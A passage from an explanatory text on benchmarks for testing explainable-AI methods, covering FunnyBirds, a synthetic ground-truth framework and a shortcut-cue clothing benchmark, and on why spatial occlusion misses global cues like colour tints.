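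That second benchmark is FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic birds whose class depends on parts such as the beak and wings. Because the birds are computer-generated, researchers can remove a wing cleanly and measure how the network's output changes. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) extends this approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and reports significant limitations in nine common explanation methods. It defines the true importance of part $j$ as $f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$, the change in output when only that part is removed. This definition is useful because it describes the network and not just the data. But in the bicycle example it would give both wheels an importance of zero, so a method that correctly identified the wheels would score lower.

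The benchmark in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) may be the most useful recent one for checking a shortcut test. It places images of clothing on photographic backgrounds and adds one of three cues: a coloured patch, a background that goes with the class, or a tint over the whole picture. The cue matches the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. A separate test set assigns the cues at random, so the fall in accuracy shows how much a network depends on them. The benchmark also provides exact masks of the clothing.

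Spatial checks can miss a cue like the tint, which is present in every region. Covering one region leaves the tint visible everywhere else, so an occlusion map could be almost blank even if the network relied only on the tint. Detecting such a cue requires changing the colour of the whole photograph.
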